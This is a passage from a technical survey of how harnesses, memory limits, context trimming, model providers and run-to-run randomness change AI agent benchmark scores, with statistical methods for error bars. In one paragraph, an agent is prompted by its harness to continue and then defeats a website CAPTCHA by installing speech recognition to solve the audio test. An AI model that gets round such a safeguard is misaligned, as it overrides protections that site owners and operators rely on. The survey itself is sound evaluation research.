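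METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had already tested the companies' harnesses without finding an advantage. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Critics suspected that these measurements were too low because METR used its own harnesses. In February 2026, METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in METR's version of ReAct. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, a METR harness that generates several possible actions and carries out the one rated highest.

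Neither difference was statistically significant. METR recalculated the results many times on randomly resampled data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans toward METR's harness. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result, so a shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain why it failed to clearly beat ReAct.

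METR ran each model in one METR harness and one company harness, which is narrower than a full crossed design. It chose the METR harness for each model based on preliminary results, which suggested that Opus did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. The tasks may also have affected the results, because companies build Claude Code and Codex for people who check in on the work, and METR's agents had nobody to talk to. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted.

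### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues answer that it often does on long tasks when the models have similar ability. Their paper, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, defines two quantities. Let B(M, H) be the score of model M in harness H.

- The harness variance HV(M) is the variance of B(M, H) across harnesses, with the model fixed.
- The model variance MV(H) is the variance of B(M, H) across models, with the harness fixed.

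They measured harness variance and model variance in a grid of three models and three harnesses, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with two runs each. GLM-5.1 scored 52.5%, 56.5% and 65.5% in the three harnesses, for a mean of 58.2%. Its harness variance, the average squared distance from that mean, was 29.6 squared percentage points. Harness variance averaged 18.5 over the three models, 7.8 times the model variance, which averaged 2.4 over the three harnesses.

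The design favored this result. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 because the three were close together on a coding leaderboard, which made a small model variance likely. They also built the harnesses to differ in quality. The weakest had no retries and could not shorten a long conversation, while the strongest had both abilities, checked its own work and could return to an earlier state. The researchers do not claim their ratio is universal, and they note that harness variance depends on which harnesses one samples.

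The table shows how much the sample matters by applying the same formulas to published scores from three more experiments, averaging each variance over the grid.

| Models, harnesses and tasks | Harness variance | Model variance |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues: 3 similar models, 3 harnesses | 18.5 | 2.4 |
| *Finding the Right Fit*, Terminal-Bench 4: 5 models, 4 harnesses | 39 | 328 |
| The same, with only the 3 strongest models | 47 | 80 |
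| The same, with only Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 | 62 | 20 |
| *Harness-Bench*, general tasks: 10 models, 7 harnesses | 26 | 47 |
| The same, without the 2 locally hosted models | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| The same 8 models, without the Nanobot harness | 2.7 | 4.6 |
| *When Agents Fail*, LOCA-Bench: 4 models, 4 harnesses | 343 | 124 |
| *When Agents Fail*, VitaBench: the same models and harnesses | 9.7 | 69 |

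Whether the model or the harness matters more depends on the models, harnesses and tasks chosen, so there is no general answer. On Terminal-Bench 4, the model variance is about eight times the harness variance across all five models, but the harness variance is three times the model variance for Claude and GLM alone. On *Harness-Bench*, the two are almost equal for eight models in seven harnesses, but the model variance is much larger without the weakest harness. For the same set of models and harnesses, the harness matters more on LOCA-Bench and the model matters far more on VitaBench.

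Zhang, Xu and colleagues do state such a set, by limiting their claim to long tasks and comparable models. But researchers tend to judge models comparable when their scores are close, and close scores mean a small model variance. The claim is not quite circular, because the harness variance could have been even smaller. Still, it is closer to a claim that harnesses matter when models hardly differ than to a claim that harnesses matter more than models.

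Changing the harness can change models' scores a lot without changing their ranking. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report an example from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that tests models and harnesses on nine benchmarks. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a harness built for software repair, and 34% in HAL's general-purpose harness. GPT-5 scored 46% and 12% respectively. Both models lost 34 points, so Claude led by 22 points in either harness.

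The harness variance, as defined, combines the harness effect shared by all the models with the interaction between model and harness. Only the interaction can change the order of the models. In Zhang, Xu and colleagues' grid, the shared effect accounts for 16.7 of the 18.5, and every model did better as the harness improved. The order of the models still changed in six of nine comparisons, but each reversal involved a gap of 2.5 points or less in at least one of the two harnesses. With 200 runs per pair, gaps that small could easily be chance.

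On Terminal-Bench 4, the proportions are reversed. The four harnesses average between 28% and 35% over the five models, and the shared effect accounts for only about 6 of the 39. The rest is interaction and chance, and chance could be as much as half of it because only one run per task counted. The difference between the two experiments makes sense because one compared a stripped-down harness with improved versions of itself, while the other compared finished harnesses from different developers, none of which was much better than the others for every model.

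The small gaps that Vats and Golev found are consistent with all of this. They compared three finished harnesses on 50 tasks, too few to rule out sizable effects. The 95% interval for their largest gap, 8 points between Goose and OpenCode with MiniMax, runs from 0 to 18 points. (Their counts of solved tasks, 17 and 22 out of 50, would make that gap 10 points.) Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that their strongest harness beat their weakest by 8.5 to 13 points, a difference that a 50-task experiment could easily miss. METR likewise tested only two models and compared harnesses that experienced developers had already refined. Neither result is good evidence that a poor harness does no harm.

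### Disclosing the harness

Both sides of this dispute want evaluators to say more about the harness. Vats and Golev would have leaderboards rank model-harness pairs and report token use and types of failure beside the pass rate. Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a Harness Card, a form that would accompany every benchmark score and describe seven layers of the harness:

- execution, including the isolated environment and the limits on steps
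- tools, including their descriptions and error messages
- context, including how the harness shortens a long conversation
- scheduling, meaning the loop and its rules for retrying
- observability, meaning which records the harness keeps
- verification, including any checks on the agent's work
- governance, including permissions and points where a person must approve an action

They also ask evaluators who run a crossed design to publish both variances, the number of reversals and a statistic called partial eta squared:

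η²ₚ = SS_interaction / (SS_interaction + SS_error)

SS stands for sum of squares, a measure of variation. The statistic is the interaction's share of the variation that remains after subtracting the average effects of models and harnesses. It tends to be too high in small grids. It can also be large without any reversal, for example when a harness widens the lead of a model that was already ahead, so readers also need the count of reversals.

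*Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* adds a third component, dividing an agent's performance among the model, the scaffold and the "world reference", the outside knowledge that the system can draw on. Its reporting template has four headings: identity, policy, budget and trace. The paper applies the template to public reports that AI systems had solved open problems in mathematics, and finds that the reports omit information needed to separate the model's contribution from that of its surroundings. These can include a proof assistant, which is a program that checks each step of a proof, and a way of splitting a hard claim into smaller ones. A Harness Card would list the proof assistant as a tool, but might not record which existing results the system could look up.

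The experiments in this section show why disclosure matters. Readers can discount Starace's largest gap because Starace reports that ReAct had different tools, and they can question the factor of 40 because Vats and Golev describe how they counted tokens. But an evaluator could try ten harnesses, report only the one that suited a favored model, and still fill in the card honestly. Two complete cards may also differ in a dozen respects, leaving readers unable to tell which difference changed the score.

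### Which part of the harness made the difference

A crossed design has the same limitation. It can show that GPT-6 Astra does better in Pi than in OpenHands, but not which difference between the harnesses is responsible, because their prompts, tools, time limits, context handling and stopping rules all change together.

*Finding the Right Fit* uses trajectories from matched runs of the same model in OpenHands and Pi to examine 192 points at which something went wrong on Terminal-Bench 4. In 180 of them, the model began responding without prompting from the harness. Much depended on whether the harness reported the failure to the model. Across the three sets of tasks, OpenHands ended 55 runs because the agent kept repeating a failing action. In 48 of those, Kimi K3 had repeated an edit command that omitted the text to write. Pi has no such rule. It also sets no time limit on shell commands,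 and 34 of its runs spent the rest of their time waiting for a command that never finished.

One task shows how such a detail can decide a result. Kimi had to move the text in an image using GIMP, an image editor. In both Pi and openJiuwen, it ran a script that lacked a command to close GIMP, so the program kept waiting for more input. In Pi, the run hung until the 40-minute deadline and failed. In openJiuwen, the shell stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out what was missing, found that GIMP had already saved the picture, checked it and passed. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its shell commands in Pi, which may partly explain why Pi suited it.

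A harness detail can raise a model's score without being an improvement. On a shopping task, GPT-6 Astra ran into a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out, and asked the user to complete it. In Pi and DeepSeek Harness, the run ended there and scored zero. OpenJiuwen automatically prompted the model to continue. The model then installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version of the test and got full marks, even though many operators would want an agent to respect that safeguard.

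These accounts are plausible, but they come from a small number of runs that the researchers chose to read closely. Besides the time limit, OpenJiuwen has different tools from Pi and prompts the model to continue when a reply breaks off. Even in the GIMP case, luck helped Kimi, because the stuck command had already saved its output. To measure the time limit's effect, someone would have to add a 300-second limit to Pi, change nothing else and rerun the tasks.

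## Experiments that change one part of the setup

Adding a time limit to Pi and changing nothing else would isolate the limit's effect. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compares five complete harnesses and also runs a test of this kind, switching the rules for deciding when a task is finished on and off inside one of them.

Despite this precision, the result may not generalize. A test in Pi would measure the limit's effect there, with one model and one set of tasks, and the effect might be larger or smaller elsewhere. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gives an example in which the model changes. Upgrading from GLM-5.3 Flash to another model, on the same task with the same budget, raised the score by 0.0152 in Pi, 0.0067 in Hermes and 0.0055 in OpenCode. An evaluator who tested only in Pi would have measured more than twice the improvement found in either of the other harnesses.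 The researchers noticed this pattern only after collecting the data, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

### How much memory the machine allows

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, began when the company's engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on their own cluster and got scores that didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of the tasks were failing because of machine errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

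The cause was how the cluster enforced its resource limits. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of a machine's memory and processors, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount for each task. One setting determines the resources a container is guaranteed, and another determines the level at which the system shuts it down. Anthropic's cluster used the recommended amount for both, so exceeding it even briefly ended the run. The service behind the official leaderboard let containers exceed it temporarily.

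Agents often need extra memory for short periods. *AgentCgroup* (2026) reports that running tests or installing software raised agents' memory use to between 500 MB and 2 GB before it fell back. Tool calls accounted for 98.5% of these bursts, and memory use could change by 2.9 GB within a second. An agent can therefore hit its memory limit even if its average use is well below it.

Anthropic ran the benchmark at six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time. The table shows three of these settings.

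| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount (1x) | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount (3x) | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within the range of chance (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Between 1x and 3x, the extra memory mostly prevented crashes. Errors fell by 3.7 points, but the rise in the success rate was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the runs that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway, because the agent hit the limit while pursuing an approach that wouldn't have worked.

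Beyond 3x, the extra memory made the tasks easier. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Preventing crashes could explain at most 1.6 points of that rise, even if every run saved from a crash succeeded. The rest must come from chance or from runs that would otherwise have ended normally with a wrong answer. With no limit, an agent can install large packages, start resource-intensive programs and run test suites that need a lot of memory.

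One task, bn-fit-modify, asks the agent to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models start by installing a standard set of Python data science packages. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only what comes with Python, which works under either limit. A memory limit can therefore favor one model over another, just as a harness can. It is reasonable to test either how well agents work with limited memory or how well they use a large machine, but a score means little unless the reader knows the memory limit.

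Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify the two container settings separately and set the upper one high enough to prevent crashes but not so high that scores rise by more than chance. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, that is about 3x. A weakness of this rule is that more differences will fall within chance in a small experiment than in a large one. The 2-point rise between 1x and 3x might be real, in which case it would become significant with enough runs. Anthropic also suggests skepticism about leaderboard leads of less than 3 points unless the setups are known to match.

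Other Claude models showed an effect in the same direction, but its size varied, and Anthropic did not rigorously test models from other companies. On 227 SWE-bench tasks with ten runs each, the score was only 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic expected a smaller effect there because these tasks need fewer resources. The difference could be due to chance, since its standard error could be as large as 1.5 points if each setting had 2,270 runs. However, the score did rise with each increase in memory.

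The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than necessary, then chose limits that did not affect the results. Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which frontier models rarely or never reach. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), by a contributor to the benchmark, explains that version 3.0 needed the change because its limits were too low for agents to finish some tasks.

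Version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than 3.0, but the maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed 8, so the improvement isn't due to the new limits alone. The limits also don't affect every model equally. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5, and sometimes ran out of time or exceeded the maximum length for a single reply. A setting that allows longer replies might have helped, but the maintainers had not enabled it.

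### What the harness keeps in the context

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a change to the harness itself by comparing two configurations of Yuj, a coding harness that Lewis built. The control configuration shows the model the whole conversation at every step. When the conversation no longer fits in the context window (the most text the model can read at once), the run stops, even if the patch is unfinished.

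In the treatment configuration, once the prompt fills half the context window, the harness makes room by shortening older tool results, such as file contents and test logs, to their beginning and end. The four newest results stay complete. For each older result, the maximum length halves every time the number of newer results doubles. The harness keeps the full text in its own records, and it never shortens the task description or the model's replies.

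The treatment also detects stalled work, such as when the model repeats a command that keeps failing or rereads files without editing anything, and sends a fixed message suggesting that the model try something else. A third group of rules corrects badly formed test commands and blocks forbidden ones. The "one part" changed in this experiment is therefore one package of settings.

Lewis ran an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, once per task in each configuration, with a limit of 480 seconds per attempt. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the control solved 43 tasks and the treatment solved 72. The treatment solved 34 tasks that the control did not, and the control solved 5 that the treatment did not. Lewis then repeated the comparison with larger windows.

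| Context window (tokens) | Solved by control | Solved by treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 | 102 | 101 |

Trimming's advantage disappears with the largest window, 262,144 tokens, because fewer than 1% of tasks fill it. Trimming helps with a small window because a coding agent has to read before it can edit. In the control configuration, everything the agent reads stays in the window, so on a large codebase the run can end before the agent has changed a line. Lewis estimated how much reading a task could require before half the runs ended this way, and trimming raised that amount about 2.5-fold.

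The table also shows that the control produced 59 fewer solutions with a 20,480-token window than with a 262,144-token one. The treatment's 29 extra solutions made up about half of that difference. (Lewis ran the three comparisons at different times, so other small things may have changed between them.) The experiment doesn't show that trimming would help a frontier model with unused space in its window, though longer tasks can fill a larger window too.

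Part of the gain also comes from running the model for more turns. The treatment used 6,517 turns in total and the control 3,280, because many control runs stopped early. Trimming is supposed to help by letting runs continue, but this means the treatment did not solve more tasks for the same amount of computation.

Lewis did not test the parts of the package separately. With the smallest window, trimming shortened something in 140 of the 169 runs, while the harness responded to a stall in only 31. With the largest window, the treatment still included stall handling but had no advantage. These results suggest that trimming produced most of the benefit. Results on FeatureBench, a benchmark about adding features to software, are less clear. Even with the largest window, the average share of target tests that a patch fixed rose from 23.9% to 30.7%, although each configuration completed only 5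 of 183 tasks. That comparison is weaker evidence because it paired an older version of the treatment with a newer control.

The control behaves much like mini-swe-agent, a harness that researchers often use, so it is not an unusually weak baseline, even though many harnesses shorten long conversations in some way. When Lewis ran GPT-5.5 on all 500 tasks with each, the outcomes matched on 87.6% of them. The treatment also helped three other open models without any adjustment. Devstral solved 53 tasks instead of 22, Qwen3.8 solved 54 instead of 32, and Nemotron solved 25 instead of 16.

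One explanation for why hiding old text does so little harm is that a coding agent can usually open a file again. *When the harness decides success* (Lencevicius, 2026) tested this explanation with an artificial task in which the harness dropped a fact that the model needed. When the model could look the fact up again, it did so and succeeded as often as before. When it could not, its success rate fell to the level of guessing. Trimming reduced success by 92.5 percentage points more when the model could not look the fact up. A trimming rule that works well for software repair could therefore cause failures when an agent can't retrieve its earlier observations, as in a game or a conversation with a customer.

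Lencevicius also tested which differences between two harnesses accounted for a gap in one model's scores. On four games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games, the model scored 63 points lower in the benchmark's standard harness, which drops old turns, than in one adapted to the model's provider. The table shows how much of the gap each change to the standard harness closed.

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Replay of the model's earlier reasoning | Share of the gap closed |
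|---|---|---|---|
| Summarized | No | No | 43% |
| Summarized | Yes | No | 86% |
| Summarized | No | Yes | 100% |

Adding a replay of the model's reasoning to the summaries raises the share of the gap closed from 43% to 100%, but inviting the model to take notes produces most of that increase without any replay. Notes and replay partly substitute for each other, so the value of one depends on whether the other is present. Replay therefore doesn't account for a fixed 57% of the gap, and even a perfectly controlled experiment on one part can't assign that part a fixed number of points.

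Developers run such experiments on their own products. In April 2026, after users complained that Claude Code had become worse, Anthropic's engineers removed lines from its system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives) to see what each one did. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one new instruction that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. On one evaluation, this instruction lowered the results of both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. The evaluations run during several weeks of testing before release had shown no decline.

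A second fault was even harder to find. Claude Code was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, so the agent no longer had a record of why it was doing things. Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problem at first, because it arose only after such a break and benchmark runs seldom pause that long. A controlled comparison can detect an effect only if the test tasks create the conditions for it.

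### Operating systems and model providers

Factors outside the harness's code, such as the operating system, can affect what an agent builds. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes giving four models the same prompts on Linux and on Windows. Several models chose Microsoft's .NET framework on Windows and Python or Node.js for the same task on Linux. One model's switch from Python to .NET produced a completely different application. The harness tells the model which operating system it is running on, and this can determine which programming language the model chooses when the prompt doesn't specify one.

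The operating system also determines the shell, the program the agent uses to run commands. Agents normally use bash or zsh on Linux and macOS, and PowerShell on Windows. Models have seen far more bash than PowerShell in training, and according to Microsoft they write better commands in bash and recover from errors more reliably. The agent's skill with the shell affects every later step of a long run.

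Folder names can affect what an agent does. Microsoft tested which cloud service agents would choose if the prompt didn't name one, and the agents chose Microsoft's own service, Azure. But the tests ran under a user called "azureuser", so the word "azure" appeared in every file path the agent saw, and Microsoft could not tell whether the choice reflected a real preference. Running the same test under a neutral name would show whether it did, and Microsoft now recommends neutral paths. Its developers also saw agents skip logins and simplify error handling in folders with names such as "poc" (proof of concept) or "test".

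Microsoft's account helps identify what to control, but it gives no scores or numbers of runs, so readers can't judge how large the effects are or how much is due to chance. Changing the operating system also changes several other things, including the shell, the installed tools and the information the harness gives the model. To separate their effects, an evaluator could keep the machine the same and change only the operating system named in the prompt.

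The provider serving a model is another outside influence on its score. Epoch AI measured this by running five open models on GPQA-Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else constant and averaging four runs for each. Every model's score differed between providers. Besides the faults already described, some providers cut off answers below their advertised length limit, even when the request asked for more. This affects models that reason at length. For example, gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer the benchmark's questions properly, and some providers don't allow that many.

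These faults resemble the two effects of memory in Anthropic's experiment. A refused request is an accident, like a crash from a momentary burst of memory use, and the evaluator can repeat it. A low limit on length changes what the model can do, so repeating the request won't help. In its own experiment, Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers, which exaggerates the difference a careful evaluator would see. For its published scores, it normally repeats runs until the errors are gone.

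Providers also served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Evaluators are quickest to test new models, so early scores may understate what these models can do.

The interface through which a harness sends its requests can also affect scores. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a 23-percentage-point difference on tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most providers support. Epoch AI repeats this figure but did not test it.

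*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) shows how many versions of one model can be available. In its sample from late 2025, 23 of the 29 providers offered DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices tended to cluster around the developer's own, while speed, context length, supported features and error handling varied more. The study observed services in ordinary use and did not measure the quality of answers, so it does not show which services would score higher.

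### Adding tools, skills and specialist agents

Companies keep adding to their harnesses, usually assuming that another tool can only help. In *EvoHarnessBench*, Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested this by enlarging a harness in stages while keeping the model and its instructions the same. They added either tools, skills (written procedures that the agent can look up) or specialist agents to which a lead agent can delegate work, and they never removed anything. Each stage also introduced new tasks that needed at least one of the additions, and the agent attempted the earlier tasks again with the larger harness.

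Backward transfer measures what happens to the earlier tasks. Let P(t, i) be the share of tasks in group i that the agent passes with the harness from stage t, let nᵢ be the number of tasks in that group, and let T be the final stage. Then

backward transfer = Σ nᵢ [P(T, i) − P(i, i)] / Σ nᵢ,

where the sums cover every group except the last. P(i, i) is the result when the group first appeared, and P(T, i) is the result on the same tasks at the end. A negative value means that the agent now fails tasks it used to solve, even though everything it needs is still available. Ke and colleagues call this harness-induced forgetting. They report the change in relative terms, so a fall from a 50% pass rate to 40% would count as −20%.

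The worst results were −5.3% for tools, −4.0% for skills and −34.7% for specialist agents. The last figure comes from GPT-5 running in Codex on tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of varied work done with professional software. The agent passed only 4.2% of these tasks with the growing harness, which is between two and three of the 63 tasks listed, so a drop of a third could be a single task. This result is a reason to check for forgetting when a team of agents grows, but it is poor evidence of how much forgetting to expect.

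To find out what went wrong, Ke and colleagues examined the lead agent's choices on a different set of tasks, EnterpriseOps-Gym, which simulates office systems such as customer service and human resources. For tasks the agent had solved before the expansion, they compared which specialists it called before and after. The set of specialists it called changed by 25% on tasks it now failed and by 13% on tasks it still solved. The more common problem was that the lead agent stopped calling a specialist it had used when it solved the task. New specialists were rarely the direct problem.

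This comparison starts from tasks the agent solved the first time, and some of those successes were lucky. The agent would fail some of these tasks on a second attempt even with an unchanged harness, and those failures could also involve different specialists. The backward-transfer measure avoids this problem. Rerunning the same tasks with the old harness would show how much of the apparent forgetting was caused by the harness change.

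Additions can also help. On EnterpriseOps-Gym, GPT-5 passed 30.2% of the tasks with the full catalog of tools and 26.0% with only the tools each task required, but it used almost three times as many tokens with the full catalog. The pass rate on that benchmark was 18.9% with either set of skills, probably because a skill takes up no space in the context until the agent looks it up. The larger pool of specialists raised the pass rate there from 6.5% to 8.8%, but the result with the larger pool varied by about 4.5 points between repeated runs, which is more than the improvement.

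## How much scores vary when nothing is changed

The 4.5-point spread on EnterpriseOps-Gym came from running the same agent, in the same harness, on the same tasks. An evaluator needs to know how large this variation is before attributing a small score difference to a model or a harness.

### Why identical runs diverge

A model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. Unlikely tokens come up more often at a high temperature, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token.

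A model at temperature 0 often gives different answers to the same prompt, although in principle it should always give the same one. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different result. That difference can be enough to change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. Providers process many customers' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Thinking Machines, in an analysis that Willison (2025) quotes, identifies changing batch sizes as the main reason hosted models give different outputs for the same prompt. The batch size depends on how busy the provider is, which an evaluator can't control.

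The agent's surroundings vary too. A test that finishes just within its time limit on one run may time out on the next. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists outside services and the scoring method as further sources of randomness. When a second model plays the customer, its replies can also differ between runs.

Differences between runs can grow because an agent reads its own earlier output at every step. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the model Qwen3-32B, at temperature 0, on a task from the web framework Django. The agent had to add a method to the Paginator class. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the program.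 The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

Runs usually diverge this early. For one agent, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5 at the model's usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0. Many of these differences must be harmless, since runs with different wording often reach the same result. The Django case shows how a small difference can change a run's result, but not how often that happens. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer runs to vary more, which is plausible, but their experiment did not test it.

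### Sixty thousand runs on the same 500 tasks

To measure the effect on scores, Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories. The table gives the mean of the ten scores in percent, with their standard deviation in brackets.

| Model | Harness | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
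|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4 (0.7) | 16.4 (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9 (1.4) | 22.3 (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4 (1.0) | 20.4 (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4 (1.5) | 19.2 (1.5) |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5 (1.1) | 63.8 (1.6) |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9 (1.5) | 35.4 (1.7) |

The best and worst of the ten scores were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, depending on the combination. This range overstates the difference between two typical runs, because it widens as runs are added. At the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs differ by a little under 2 points on average. A 2-point improvement from one run of each agent is therefore weak evidence that one agent is better. A large difference is much stronger evidence, such as Devstral-2 scoring 29 points higher in nano-agent than in R2E-Gym.

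Temperature 0 did not make the scores more stable. The standard deviation was the same in two of the six comparisons and higher in the other four, although ten runs give only a rough estimate of it. Temperature 0 also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other, so an evaluator who chose it for stability would have measured a worse agent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) similarly advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. If a model has a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly, temperature 0 turns that into certain success, and it turns a 40% chance into certain failure. This removes the randomness within each question but increases the differences between questions.

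### The error bar on one score

The standard deviations in the table describe what happens when an agent repeats the same 500 tasks. Most readers want to know how well it repairs software in general, and the 500 tasks are only a sample of that work. Miller treats a benchmark's tasks as a random draw from a much larger collection. If an agent attempts n tasks once each and solves a share p of them, the standard error is

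SE = √(p(1 − p) / n),

and the 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × SE. At 70% on 500 tasks, SE = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or 2.05 points. The interval is about ±4 points, from 66% to 74%. It should be wider if the tasks come in related groups, such as several bugs from one project. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, allowing for the groups tripled the standard error.

This interval covers both luck in the runs and luck in which tasks the benchmark contains. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise. For example, Devstral-2 scored 63.5% on 500 tasks in nano-agent. The formula gives a standard error of 2.15 points for that score, but the scores varied by only 1.1 points from run to run. The variances of independent sources of noise add, so run-to-run luck accounts for about 1.1² / 2.15², or a quarter, of the total variance.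 The rest comes from the choice of tasks, and running the same tasks again doesn't reduce it.

Wang shows the danger of ignoring data noise with an example of two models, each of which answers a given question the same way every time. One gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other gets 52. Repeating the test would always produce the same 2-point gap, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse it. Wang criticizes the original Terminal-Bench paper for basing its error bars only on repeated runs.

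### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Much of the data noise cancels out when two agents attempt the same tasks, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. Suppose agent A solves 72% of 500 tasks and agent B solves 68%. If they had attempted separate sets of tasks, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 2.9 points, so the 4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

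On a shared set, the evaluator can take the difference task by task. Tasks that both agents solve or both fail contribute nothing to the gap. Say A alone solves 60 tasks and B alone solves 40. The standard error of the difference is then

√(60 + 40 − (60 − 40)² / 500) / 500 = 2.0 points.

The 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 7.9 points, so A's lead is now barely statistically significant. Pairing also helps with real results. Of the 169 tasks in Lewis's experiment on trimming the context, one configuration solved 34 that the other failed, and the other solved 5 that the first failed. Pairing reduces the standard error there from 5.1 points to 3.5.

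This calculation needs the results for each task, which many leading benchmarks, including SWE-bench, release. For readers with only the overall scores, Wang offers a rule of thumb based on a large number of model pairs. When each model is run once on the same tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about the same as the standard error of a single score. For two agents near 70% on SWE-bench Verified, a lead of less than about 4 points could therefore be due to chance.

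### More tasks or more runs

An evaluator who can afford more runs can use them on new tasks or repeat the old ones. With K runs on each of n tasks, Miller's analysis gives

variance of the score = V_tasks / n + V_runs / (nK),

where V_tasks measures how much the chance of success varies between tasks and V_runs is the average variance between runs of one task. The second term depends only on the total number of runs, nK, however the evaluator divides them up. The first term shrinks only with new tasks. For a given number of runs, new tasks therefore always give a score at least as precise, provided they are as well made as the old ones.

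The same holds for paired comparisons. In Miller's example, two models answer 198 questions once each, and the smallest difference the test could reliably detect is about 13 points. Answering each question ten times would reduce this to 7.5 points. Answering 1,980 different questions once each, which takes the same number of answers, would reduce it to about 4.

But good agent tasks are expensive to build, and repeating runs is a reasonable substitute for adding tasks when the agents are similar. Pairing then removes most of the data noise, and what remains is mostly prediction noise, which repeats reduce. For two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point, Wang found that data noise on SWE-bench Verified was about a sixth of prediction noise.

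Evaluators may still need many repeats. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that if an agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs about 9 full runs of SWE-bench Verified to detect a 2-point difference reliably, and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. The calculation leaves out data noise, so these runs can show only which agent is better on those 500 tasks.

A company that wants an agent for one particular job has no other tasks to add. *Identical Runs, Different Results* studies this case with one task, improving a program that predicts late flights. Each of three agents ran 52 times with each of two models. The standard deviation of a typical agent-model pair's scores (0.0107) was larger than the gap between the best and worst pairs' averages (0.0095). When the researchers compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out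 ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two agents with the same average can differ in how dependable they are. Two measures bring this out:

- pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k runs.
- pass^k is the chance of success in all k runs.

If an agent's chance of solving a task is p on each independent run, pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k. At p = 0.7, pass@4 is 1 − 0.3⁴, or 99%, and pass^4 is 0.7⁴, or 24%.

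In practice nobody knows p, so evaluators estimate both measures from m runs of each task. If c of those runs succeed, the task contributes

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark's result is the average over tasks. A task that the agent solves in 7 of 10 runs, for example, contributes 1 − 3/45 (93%) to pass@2 and 21/45 (47%) to pass^2.

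You can skip this step and put the benchmark average into the simple formulas only if every task is equally hard for the agent. The first three rows below show invented agents that average 70%, and the last shows a real result from *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial auditing tasks.

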